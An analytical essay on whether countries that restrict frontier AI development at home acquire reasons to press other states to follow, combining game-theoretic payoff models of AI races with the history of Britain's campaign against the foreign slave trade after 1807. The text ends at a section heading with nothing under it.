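# Do States That Restrict Frontier AI at Home Push Others to Do the Same?

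## The claim and the two histories it draws on

Governments often forbid an activity that other governments still allow. A state that does this alone puts a burden on its own people and firms that foreigners escape. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what would happen if a country restricted its most advanced AI systems in this way. The burden might give that country a selfish reason to make others bear it too.

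The fullest precedent is Britain, which outlawed its own slave trade in 1807 and spent the next sixty years pressing other nations to give up theirs. *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law* (Martinez 2008) describes how quickly Britain's interests shifted. If other nations kept trading, the ban would only move the trade from British ships to foreign ones, and foreign colonies in the Caribbean would still receive enslaved workers when British colonies could not. The British West Indian planters, who had opposed the ban most strongly, soon supported the campaign against foreign slave traders.

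### Five links

Set out in full, the claim is a chain.

1. A state restricts itself. It puts a binding limit on its own people and firms without waiting for others to do so, which is unilateral restraint.
2. It loses ground to states that have no such limit.
3. A group at home then wants foreigners bound by the same limit, because foreign freedom costs that group something.
4. The state acts on that wish, with means that work.
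5. Other states comply, and in time the limit becomes normal.

Any link in the chain can fail, but the third has an obvious alternative. People who lose money or security because of a limit can ask their government to impose it on foreigners or to repeal it. Repeal doesn't need a foreign government's consent, so a defender of the claim has to explain why these people would choose the harder option.

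The claim is also that restricting an activity at home causes a state to push others to do the same. A government that already feared or objected to an activity might ban it at home and campaign against it abroad, a selection effect that would make the two policies go together even if the first didn't cause the second. Britain's abolitionists had moral reasons to oppose the slave trade under any flag, so their campaign abroad is little evidence of what the 1807 ban did. The planters are better evidence because the ban itself gave them a reason to oppose the foreign slave trade.

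### Frontier AI and what a limit could cover

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the training of their successors. In training, a developer processes huge amounts of data on specialised chips until the system acquires its abilities. Deployment is the later release of the finished system to users.

Few companies work at this level, and most are in the United States or China. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that American developers had built every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. Other measures show a narrower gap. According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported that American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025, with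 private investment of $285.9 billion, and Chinese companies produced 30, with $12.4 billion.

A limit could apply at several stages. Most detailed proposals start with training, because it needs so much hardware. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 graphics processors, whereas a single cluster of a few processors can run the finished model. The regime Barnett describes would forbid training runs above a set amount of computing power, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chip production. People could keep using existing systems under it.

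A cap on computing power becomes less effective over time because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Estimates cited by Barnett put the reduction at a factor of 3 to 60 a year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) therefore proposes restricting some AI research as well as hardware. Other proposals would add controls on deployment. The campaign group PauseAI (2024), for example, wants an international agency to approve both large training runs and the release of finished models.

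The threshold at which a restriction applies matters as much as what it covers. PauseAI sets the threshold at GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, or at 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations used in training. The leading models of 2026 are well past GPT-4, so a country that adopted this threshold now would give up work at the centre of its AI industry. A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at practically everything, would forbid something nobody has built yet.

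### Who expects restraint to spread, and who does not

The most confident expectation that other states will follow rests on fear. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that superintelligence would kill its builders along with everyone else. Leaders who understood this would "desperately wish to sign onto a treaty and help enforce it". It acknowledges that a leader who saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of extinction might still gamble. A coalition of frightened powers would then have to change that leader's incentives, by military force if nothing else worked.

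In this version, dread of superintelligence leads states both to restrain themselves and to become enforcers, so, as in a selection effect, their restraint doesn't cause the enforcement. The second link is also missing, because a state that believes superintelligence is suicidal loses nothing it values by not building it.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a cap on training signed by the NATO countries and China, and predicts that signatories would press other states to join because the danger reaches all of humanity. Finke also recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice, so that they can stay ahead if an outsider that was far behind obtains enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit. Four months is roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. A foreign competitor could therefore lead members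 to enforce the limit or to abandon it.

A third route has no enforcer. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suggested that similar rules could develop separately in different countries, because governments share an interest in not losing power to systems they cannot control, or because social norms cross borders. Her examples include human genetic manipulation, which countries barely pursue despite its possible advantages, though she knows of no explicit coordination to avoid it. If AI limits spread this way, the fifth link could come true without the third and fourth contributing.

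Campaigners tend to start with restrictions at home. PauseAI holds that individual countries "can and should" pause now, and singles out the United States and California because nearly all the leading companies are there. It concedes that no country will risk its competitive advantage for long while others carry on, so it calls for a global pause. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published in 2026 by the London defence institute RUSI, the peer and former Defence Secretary Des Browne proposed that Britain ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition for a worldwide ban. Lord Hunt also wants Britain to lead, as he writes in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*.

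Britain is less able to repeat its own history than these proposals might suggest. In the years before 1807 its ships carried more than half of the slave trade, so the ban cost powerful people a great deal. A British AI ban would fall most visibly on Google DeepMind, the London-based arm of an American company that could move the work elsewhere. The ban might set an example, but fewer people in Britain would have an economic reason to want other countries to adopt it than was the case with the slave trade.

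In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, asks the United States, the country with the most to lose, to go first. Miotti wants Washington to prohibit superintelligence domestically and make preventing it everywhere a policy goal. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, states in an agreement could respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation.

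However, ControlAI does not favour every unilateral limit. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour call an American ban on new data centres "unilateral disarmament". Chips and current models already have military, scientific and economic uses, and Leahy and Alfour see no reason why China would respond to an American sacrifice by making its own. For limits on chips and current models, they prefer conditional restraint, in which an agreement takes effect only once enough countries have joined. They still think it good for any country to ban superintelligence on its own, because an uncontrollable system endangers the country that builds it.

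Their distinction creates a difficulty for the five-link claim. A state that bans superintelligence gives up little that it has today, so it has little competitive reason to bind other states. A ban on computing power would create that pressure at once, but a government is unlikely to adopt one alone because of what it would have to give up.

Opponents of a pause accept the second link but expect the chain to stop there. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argued that a bill in the US Congress to halt the construction of AI computing power would simply let other countries overtake American companies. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes this warning and uses game theory to examine whether a pause really is against a state's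 interest. Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of restraint open, agrees that a state slowing down alone risks falling behind its rivals, and concludes that almost any lasting restraint implies international verification.

Nora Belrose predicted something close to the claim and counted it as a reason against pausing. In a 2023 debate summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, she argued that a pause would send research to countries without one, a form of leakage, and that their governments would try to leap ahead. She expected political pressure to lift the pause to grow as those countries caught up, but also a temptation to go to war with them where domestic support for the pause was strong. On this view, domestic support helps determine whether a country repeals its pause or tries to enforce it abroad, which may be more dangerous.

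Some of the disagreement is about a country pausing alone, which the other side has not proposed. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* satirises an opponent who hears each suggestion of talks with China as a plan to stop alone. Many detailed plans are conditional. For example, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has a plan under which the United States and China would agree on terms before either paused. If rivals stop together, neither suffers the one-sided loss that the second link depends on.

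### The evidence available, and the slave trade in outline

No major AI power has yet stopped frontier development at home. US federal policy moved towards deregulation even as state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The nearest thing to a halt came in mid-2026 when, as Miotti recounts, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, and the company had to disable both. That order restricted the use of finished models, not the training of new ones. Anyone testing the claim therefore has only analogies and partial cases.

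The longest analogy is suppression, Britain's diplomatic, legal and naval effort to end other nations' slave trade. It relied on two devices that recur in the outline below, which follows Martinez. The right of search, granted by treaty, let one state's warships stop and inspect another's merchant ships in peacetime. A mixed commission was a court with judges from two treaty partners that decided whether a captured ship was a slave ship.

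| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1806 | Parliament bars British subjects from supplying slaves to the colonies of France and its allies, as a war measure. |
| 1807 | Parliament bans the slave trade to all British subjects and possessions from 1 May. The United States passes its own ban, effective in 1808. |
| 1808–1815 | The Royal Navy uses wartime search powers against foreign slave ships. In *The Amedie* (1810) a British court upholds the seizure of an American one. |
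| 1814–1815 | A peace treaty allows France five more years of slave trading, and about 750,000 Britons sign petitions in protest. The Congress of Vienna condemns the trade without setting a date for its end. France then announces an immediate ban. |
| 1817–1818 | Portugal, Spain and the Netherlands sign treaties granting a right of search and creating mixed commissions. Portugal may still trade south of the equator. In *Le Louis* (1817) a British court rules that the navy cannot search foreign ships in peacetime without such a treaty, except for piracy. |
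| 1833 | Parliament abolishes slavery itself in British colonies. |
| 1839 | Palmerston's Act authorises the navy to seize Portuguese slavers for trial in British courts. Portugal signs a stricter treaty in 1842. |
| 1845 | Aberdeen's Act does the same for Brazilian slavers. |
| 1850–1851 | British warships attack slavers in Brazilian waters and harbours. Brazil passes a new law and enforces it, and recorded imports fall from more than 30,000 people in 1850 to none in 1853. |
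| 1862 | The United States, now in civil war, accepts a right of search and mixed commissions. |
| 1867 | The trade to Cuba, the last surviving branch, comes to an end. |

Timing partly explains the first two entries. By 1806 the war had weakened France in the West Indies and at sea, and France had lost its most productive sugar colony to a slave revolt in Haiti. Martinez notes that both changes reduced the foreign competition that British commercial interests in the West Indies feared. Parliament thus took the first step when the second looked unusually easy. By contrast, an American government that stopped frontier development in 2026 would do so with a lead over China that Epoch AI measures in months.

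## When a state that restrains itself gains from restraining others

States that give up frontier development and states that continue it would both like their rivals to give it up. The five-link claim therefore holds only if restraint at home makes a rival's restraint more valuable to the state than it was before. A small model from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, shows when this happens.

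Two states each choose either to restrain themselves (R) or to develop (D). The payoff to one of them is u(own choice, rival's choice), a single number covering wealth, security and whatever else its government cares about. Thus u(R,D) is what the state gets when it holds back and its rival doesn't. Binding the rival means moving it from D to R, which is worth

- u(D,R) − u(D,D) to a state that develops, and
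- u(R,R) − u(R,D) to a state that restrains itself.

A state that restrains itself acquires a new interest in restraining others only if it gains more from their restraint than it would if it had not restrained itself. The payoffs below are invented to illustrate this.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival develops | Value of binding the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| State develops | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| State restrains itself | 3 | −6 | 9 |

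These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by developing, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual restraint to mutual development. When the state adopts a limit, the amount it gains from binding its rival rises from 4 to 9.

The same condition can be stated in terms of what the state loses by holding back. It loses 6 if its rival develops, but only 1 if its rival also holds back. The difference between these losses is 5, the same amount by which the value of binding the rival went up. Restraint therefore creates an interest in other states' restraint when a state loses less by holding back if the others do too.

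### Enforcing or repealing

Suppose that pressuring the rival lowers a state's payoff by 2 and works with probability 0.3. A restrained state that applies pressure, and keeps its limit whatever happens, can expect 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × (−6) − 2 = −5.3, which is better than the −6 it would get without applying pressure. Before the limit, when the state was still developing, applying pressure would have changed its payoff by 0.3 × 4 − 2 = −0.8 on average. In this example, the state gains from pressuring its rival only after it has restrained itself.

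Repealing its own restriction, however, returns the state to 0, which is better than either of the other outcomes. A government would prefer pressuring other states only if something lowered the payoff from repeal below −5.3. Moral commitment could do so, if voters would regard a return to the activity as a disgrace. Otherwise, pressure would have to succeed 89% of the time before a government preferred it to repeal. A government therefore needs both motives to choose pressure here, because the competitive loss makes pressure worthwhile and the moral commitment rules out repeal.

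### Payoffs under which restraint adds nothing

If u(R,R) is instead 0 and u(R,D) is −4, with the other payoffs unchanged, binding the rival is worth 4 to a developing state and 0 − (−4) = 4 to a restrained one. The limit still lowers the state's payoff by 4 whatever its rival does, but it gives the state no additional reason to interfere with the rival.

Payoffs like these arise when governments care only about relative position. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contains a formula of this kind for the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. The formula sets a country's security equal to its own capability minus the product of its opponent's capability and a rivalry coefficient. If development adds 4 units of capability and the coefficient is 1, this gives the payoffs in the previous paragraph. A higher coefficient increases the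 value of restraining the rival by the same amount whether or not a state restrains itself.

This matters for AI because people who warn against falling behind are usually concerned with relative position. In a race where only relative position matters, a state may well try to hold its rival back, but it would try just as hard without a limit of its own, and having one only adds a motive to repeal it.

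### What models of AI races imply

Most published models of AI races include the four payoffs needed to test the claim, although they were not built for that purpose. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. One of the countries is certain to build AGI. The first to do so receives A, and the other receives B. Countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to be first, while a baseline country facing an accelerated one comes first with a probability x of less than one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents shared dangers such as loss of control or war.

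If the baseline pace counts as restraint, binding the rival is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) to an accelerating country and (0.5 − x)(A − B) + c to a baseline one. The difference is c, the shared danger. Binding the rival removes that danger only if the country isn't accelerating too, because acceleration by either country is enough to create it.

The result depends on the assumption that one accelerating country creates as much danger as two, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. If one creates a danger of c₁ and two create c₂, a state's own restraint increases its gain from restraining the other by c₁ − (c₂ − c₁). This is positive only when the first country to accelerate creates more danger than the second adds.

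*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) makes the opposite assumption in an example of a pause agreement. It sets the probability of catastrophe at 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Binding the rival is then worth 2.2 to a country that advances and 1.9 to one that pauses, so a country gains slightly less from restraining its rival if it restrains itself. If one country advancing carried the same 40% risk as two, the same formulas would give 1.2 for a country that advances and 2.1 for one that pauses, and restraint at home would again increase the gain from restraining the rival.

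Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give reasons for both in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They warn that the least cautious developer could decide the outcome for everyone, in which case most of the danger comes from the first racer. They also expect competition to take time and money away from safety research, which would make a second racer more dangerous than the first.

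The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* supports the claim more clearly. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, and a pausing state has none. A safe win is worth 1, and both states lose C if control is lost. Suppose the states are equally matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. When C is 1, the formulas then give a racing state a gain of 0.30 from restraining the other, and a pausing state a gain of 0.44. When C is 5, the gains are 0.41 and 0.93.

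In one case of the same model, repeal would leave the restrained state worse off. If one state is ahead, with an 88% chance of winning when both follow the same policy, and C is 2, the leader does better by pausing even while the laggard races, and the laggard does better by racing. Binding the laggard is worth 0.37 to a leader that pauses and 0.09 to one that races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calls this situation Subversion. It is close to the position of a frightened United States with a less frightened China behind it, and it gives the leader a reason to enforce restraint on the other state out of self-interest, without any moral commitment. But a pausing state in this model still has a 62% chance of winning, so its pause resembles careful development more than a halt. A ban on training would hurt the leader more and could make repeal attractive again.

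Greater fear on both sides would not necessarily lead to more enforcement. If two states are equally matched and C is above about 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. A rival that shared this estimate of C would therefore pause too, leaving nobody to enforce against. The claim holds only if the rivals differ in their position or their beliefs.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to develop if the other doesn't. Their reason is that a race would raise the risks of great-power war, of losing control of AI and of undermining liberal democracy. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that accumulating shared risks could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. *The AI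 Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, also disputes the usual description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, a state always gains more from binding its rival if it also restrains itself, because u(R,R) exceeds u(D,R) and u(D,D) exceeds u(R,D), where u(R,D) is the state's payoff when it restrains itself and its rival develops. In a prisoner's dilemma, restraining itself may or may not increase that gain.

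The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) are less encouraging. In a single round, unsafe play earns 2.4 against a safe player and 2 against an unsafe one, while safe play earns 1 and 0.6 respectively. A player therefore gains 0.4 from binding its rival, whether or not it plays safe itself. Two safe players do worse than two unsafe ones unless the risk of disaster over the whole race exceeds about 13%. The finding in the title also suggests that a state that sees itself falling behind may simply repeal its restrictions, although an idealised game is weak evidence about governments.

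The table gives these results in each model's own units, so values can be compared only within a row. The last column shows what a restrained state gains by repealing its limit while its rival develops.

| Payoffs | Value of binding the rival to a developer | Value to a restrained state | Gain from repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Contrary illustration | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Abraham and colleagues | (0.5 − x)(A − B) | (0.5 − x)(A − B) + c | (0.5 − x)(A − B) |
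| Gan | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, one round | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, equal states, C = 5 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, leader, C = 2 | 0.09 | 0.37 | −0.06 |

A restrained state gains from repeal in every row except the last. The models therefore give some support to the third link of the chain, but only if one reckless developer is enough to endanger everyone. They give a restrained state little reason to prefer enforcement to repeal.

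### Separating restraint from the concern behind it

The causal effect of restraint is how much adopting a limit changes the value to a state of binding its rival, if the state's beliefs stay the same. In the opening illustration, this effect is 5. Observers can usually only compare a state that adopted a limit with another that didn't, and the two probably had different concerns from the start.

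A government that objects to the activity on moral grounds might count a rival's development as an extra loss of 6. Binding the rival would then be worth 10 to it if it develops and 15 if it restrains itself, compared with 4 for a developer with no such objection. Someone comparing the restrained government with that developer would find a gap of 11 and might attribute all of it to the limit, although 6 of it is a selection effect that comes from the moral objection. Under the contrary payoffs, the gap would be 6 and the limit would have caused none of it. In both cases, the restrained government has more reason than the developer to push for binding the rival.

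Concern and restraint together can also raise the value of binding a rival by more than the sum of their separate effects. Under the formulas in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, if one of two equal states raises its estimate of C from 1 to 5 and then pauses, the value of binding its rival rises from 0.30 to 0.93. The higher estimate adds 0.11, and the pause then adds 0.52. Without the higher estimate, the pause would have added only 0.14.

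The case of the West Indian planters is closer to the comparison needed, because the ban itself changed their interests. It also helps to know whether a government was already pressuring foreigners before it restricted its own people.

### Leakage and regulatory competition

Leakage worsens the position of a state that restrains itself alone, because some of the forbidden activity moves to its rival. Suppose that leakage lowers the restrained state's payoff, u(R,D), by 2, from −4 in the contrary illustration to −6. The payoff from mutual restraint stays the same, since an activity that both states forbid cannot move from one to the other. Binding the rival is now worth 6 to a restrained state and still 4 to a developer. Leakage can therefore create the new interest even in a purely positional race, but it also increases the reward for repeal by 2.

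In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe leakage as a contest between governments and companies. A government first regulates conduct on its own territory. Companies then comply, leave the market, or move the activity to a more permissive country while still serving their old customers. If they move, the government can tolerate the evasion or extend its law to what they do abroad.

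The last step has precedents. After a US court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which makes American companies hand over data wherever they store it. American and European authorities also began to prosecute foreign cartels that raised prices in their markets. In these cases a domestic rule came first and evasion led the government to extend its reach abroad, as the causal version of the claim requires. But the new rules bound companies, and a government that can control foreign conduct through companies doing business on its territory has less need to change another government's policy.

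The host country may also resist, because it benefits from the activity that the other state wants to restrict. Lancieri and colleagues point to Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation. Ireland gained well-paid jobs and exports, while other EU countries bore some of the costs.

How much frontier AI development would move to less restrictive countries depends on what a limit covers. Large physical assets are hard to move out of a government's reach, but companies can supply digital services from almost anywhere. Google scanned books in the United States, where copyright law was more favourable, and still offered the service to Europeans. Similarly, an AI company could train a model in a permissive country and sell access everywhere. But it would first need a data centre there, and one large enough for frontier training would take time to build. Lancieri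 and colleagues consider evasion fairly rare even among digital firms, partly because companies expect governments to respond.

Some warnings about leakage come from companies that stand to gain from looser rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises the argument that countries must sacrifice safety oversight to stay competitive, and cites OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will push development towards countries with little oversight. It also calls the idea that Chinese AI is a "wild west" largely a myth. A rival with serious rules of its own would attract less of the work a state forbids at home, so that state would have less reason to pressure it.

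Companies can favour common rules too, because conflicting national requirements are expensive. But Lancieri and colleagues doubt that the United States or the European Union will get others to adopt its AI rules, because countries have too much at stake to accept foreign control. They expect fragmentation with occasional cooperation. In a shorter article on the same model, they interpret President Trump's deregulatory order of January 2025 as a possible invitation for companies to move to the United States, which makes strict rules elsewhere more costly to keep. If they are right, leakage will make restricting states want to bind others, but it won't get the others to agree.

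### Free-riding on a shared danger

A rival can benefit from another country's restraint without offering anything in return. In Gan's example, when one of two racing countries pauses, the risk of catastrophe falls from 40% to 20% for both. The country that keeps advancing also gains strategically, and its payoff rises from 1.0 to 3.2. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, examine free-riding, cheating and cutting corners as incentives that AI governance has to overcome. They consider national standards a weak remedy where countries are racing to the bottom, and they know of no clear case in which great powers refrained from developing a powerful military technology without an available substitute.

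Enforcers can also free-ride on one another. Suppose that two restrained states each value binding a third at 9, and that pressure from either works with probability 0.3. Each gains 2.7 on average if the other applies the pressure, but only 0.7 if it applies the pressure itself and loses 2 by doing so. If it would lose 3, neither state would act alone, even though the pressure would be worth 5.4 to the two together.

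The danger that a restrained state faces from its rival also changes with time. Gan simulates a leader with a six-month lead over a follower that gets most of its progress from the leader's discoveries. When the leader halts, the follower loses that source of progress and needs 12 months to catch up. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers the global probability of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. Binding the follower to the same pause lowers it by only two more percentage points, to 27%. After 12 months the leader can't keep pausing alone without losing its lead, but a joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%. These figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from both. If each country's programme runs to completion regardless, the joint 24-month pause leaves the risk at 79%.

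A poorly chosen limit could make enforcement urgent much sooner. One rule in Gan's simulation slows the leader whenever its monthly risk would exceed a ceiling. If the follower is ignored, the rule cuts the danger from the leader's own systems from 75% to 65%. But when the follower is racing, the rule raises the global danger from 80% to 97%, because the leader slows down late, when systems are most dangerous, and the follower catches up. A government in that position would have good reason to restrain the follower or abandon the ceiling.

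### Whether acting first gives away a bargaining chip

Negotiators often object that a state which stops before its rival has agreed to stop has nothing left to trade. Leahy and Alfour's warning about "unilateral disarmament" partly made this objection. It holds in the opening illustration if the rival has the same payoffs. While both states develop, the rival gets 0 and would get 3 under an agreement. Once the first state has stopped on its own, the rival gets 4 and would drop to 3 by joining. The first state then needs pressure to obtain an agreement that it might have secured earlier by offering to stop if the rival did.

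The usual reply is that an offer does little if the rival doesn't believe it. If developing against a restrained opponent yields 2 instead of 4, the illustration becomes a trust dilemma. The rival would now like to join a mutual halt, but it would get −6 if it stopped and the other state didn't. Stopping makes sense only if it is at least about 86% sure that the other state will stop too. A promise may not inspire that much confidence, but a limit already in force that requires sacrifice might. Acting first also gives up nothing here, because the rival improves its payoff from 2 to 3 by following. The objection therefore holds in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the trust dilemma.

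*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) analyses a related problem. One state is about to gain a decisive advantage from powerful AI, and another may attack first because it fears for its sovereignty. The leading state tries to signal that it would not exploit its advantage, and how much it would gain from exploiting it later depends partly on the signal it sent. The paper deals with how a state would use powerful AI, whereas a limit on training affects whether the state builds such AI at all. In both cases, though, a signal is more credible than a statement if the state would lose something by betraying it.

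A state can also send a signal that requires less sacrifice than a halt. Rendall and colleagues recommend that countries do safety research on their own and share the results, since no state benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. If they are right, reassurance could achieve more than pressure, which might provoke such a race.

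A state that stops first has one source of leverage left, the threat to resume. In the agreement Gan models, a country that discovers its rival secretly advancing resumes development, because racing has a payoff of 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. The prospect of that response deters the rival. Under the much higher risks in Gan's simulation, the leader at first prefers to wait even after discovering a breach. Its threat is then not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters the rival until safety research has made a race less deadly.

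The same tension applies to moral commitment, which protects a limit from repeal but also makes the threat of repeal less believable. In the opening illustration, a state will repeal its limit after pressure fails only if its loss from repealing is less than 6. If it plans to do that, trying pressure first is better than repealing immediately when the loss is more than about 3.7. Between those values, the state is committed enough to try enforcement and can still believably threaten to resume development. Above 6, it will keep its limit whatever its rival does, so it needs another means of pressure, which a long halt may have weakened.

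## What British planters, consumers and abolitionists wanted after 1807

Parliament restricted the supply of captives to Britain's rivals before it restricted the supply to British colonies. The Foreign Slave Trade Act of 23 May 1806 forbade British subjects to import slaves into the territory of any foreign state, enemy or neutral, and barred foreign slave ships from fitting out in British ports. According to its full title, given in UK Parliament's *An Act to prevent the Importation of Slaves*, the Act also strengthened an order of August 1805 that had banned, with some exceptions, the import of slaves into colonies Britain captured during the war.

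### The 1806 Act as a war measure

The government defended the bill as a way to avoid helping the enemy. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, it told the House of Lords on 7 May that British investors in the previous war had put so much money into captured islands that the islands' exports equalled Jamaica's. Britain then gave the islands back at the peace. Hansard shows that the Earl of Westmorland, who spoke against the bill, accepted this part of the bill. He objected to losing the trade with Spanish America, where the sale of slaves gave cover for selling £2 million of British manufactures.

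Opponents also used the war as an argument. Hansard records that in April an MP named Rose told the Commons that exporters could not afford another loss, because British ships now faced exclusion from Prussian ports. According to a speech of 1 May, also in Hansard, the exports at stake were worth £2.8 million a year.

William Wilberforce and the other abolitionists in Parliament said little about the bill. UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade* describes this as a strategy to play down how much of the trade the bill would end, and says opponents understood the bill's reach only by the third reading. The political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), think the pretence fooled no one. When a critic accused the prime minister, Lord Grenville, of disguising abolition as national interest, Grenville replied that he would be glad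 "not of the disguise, but of the abolition".

The Act complicates the causal claim because British politicians saw an advantage in keeping slaves from rival colonies while their own colonies were still buying them. Part of Britain's motive for later stopping foreign slavers therefore existed before its own ban. The argument about rivalry also won acceptance for a bill that its drafters wanted on moral grounds.

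### How the 1807 ban changed the planters' interests

The 1806 Act hurt slave merchants, who stood to lose between two-thirds and three-quarters of their business, but planters in the older British colonies could still buy captives. The general ban of 1807 ended those purchases, while foreign planters could keep buying. Slavers shipped an average of 525,000 people per decade across the Atlantic from 1811 to 1850, according to Kaufmann and Pape, and by the late 1830s Cuba and Brazil were the only large buyers left.

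In the first 35 years after the ban, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. Britain's share of the world's sugar dropped from 55% in 1805 to 15% by 1850. Emancipation in the 1830s caused part of that fall, so the figures reflect the combined effect of both reforms.

A planter in Jamaica could hope that Parliament would reopen the slave trade, keep foreign sugar out with a tariff, help him hire workers from Africa or India, or stop Cuba and Brazil from importing captives. Reopening the trade had a precedent in France, which had abolished both the slave trade and slavery in the 1790s and restored them in 1802, but abolitionist opinion in Britain was too strong for any government to try it.

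For most of the period, high duties on foreign sugar gave British planters the British market almost to themselves. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that this cost consumers £5 million to £5.5 million a year between 1835 and 1846. A Jamaican planter could lose sales to Cuba elsewhere in Europe and still sell at a high price in London. The tariff therefore reduced his losses from foreign slave trading and gave him less reason to press for enforcement.

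He still had some reason. Kaufmann and Pape acknowledge in a footnote that the planters and the merchants who dealt with them, known at the time as the West India interest, supported aggressive action against foreign slavers because it would deprive competitors of labour.

### The Jamaica campaign of 1849 and 1850

The planters' reasoning is easiest to follow after 1846, when Parliament began to remove the tariff. In May 1849 the guests at a dinner party in Jamaica, including the bishop, the vice-chancellor and several magistrates, signed a request for a public meeting about the treaties in which Spain and Brazil had promised to give up the slave trade. The Kingston Committee's *The Jamaica Movement, for Promoting the Enforcement of the Slave-Trade Treaties*, printed in London in 1850 for free distribution, records the campaign that followed. The signatories wanted to serve humanity and relieve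 the colonies' "deep distress" by enforcing the treaties.

At the meeting in Spanish Town on 24 May, the colony's attorney-general, Dowell O'Reilly, moved the first resolution, which declared that landowners in thinly populated colonies such as Jamaica, Guiana and Trinidad could not hope to keep cultivating the soil while planters in Cuba, Puerto Rico and Brazil could still buy new slaves. According to the campaign's book, Parliament could either restore "the exploded system of protection, which no man ventures to ask for", or put the competitors on an equal footing by enforcing the treaties and ending the slave trade.

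People who had lost money because of a limit at home asked their government to impose the same limit abroad, which is what defenders of the chain would want to find for its third link. By their own account, they asked because they no longer expected the tariff to come back.

Their preferred method came from David Turnbull, an abolitionist who had served as British consul in Havana. Under a draft agreement that Palmerston sent to Spain in 1840, the mixed commission in Havana could have summoned anyone in Cuba who held a person suspected of having recently arrived from Africa. The owner would have had to prove that this person was born in Spain's American territories or had arrived before 30 October 1820. If he could not, the commission would have freed the captive. Turnbull expected planters to stop buying people whom the commission might free at any time, and slavers to stop supplying them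 once nobody would buy. Spain delayed its answer and pressed for Turnbull's recall.

Turnbull also thought that some Cuban planters would gain from enforcement. A field slave sold for at least $1,000 in nearby parts of the United States, but continued imports kept the price of a newly arrived African in Cuba below a third of that. If imports stopped, planters who already had all the workers they needed would see the market value of those workers rise.

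The campaign is weaker evidence of planter pressure than its resolutions suggest. Turnbull himself evidently hosted the dinner, and his guest David King, a visiting minister from Glasgow, proposed taking up the subject. King told the meeting that missionaries and schoolmasters were leaving the island because its people could no longer support them. Abolitionists supplied the plan and much of the leadership, and the colony's economic distress gave them an audience. The book also includes a complaint that the British public had become apathetic about the slave trade, which suggests that the colonists had not yet had much influence in London.

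### Consumers and the sugar duties

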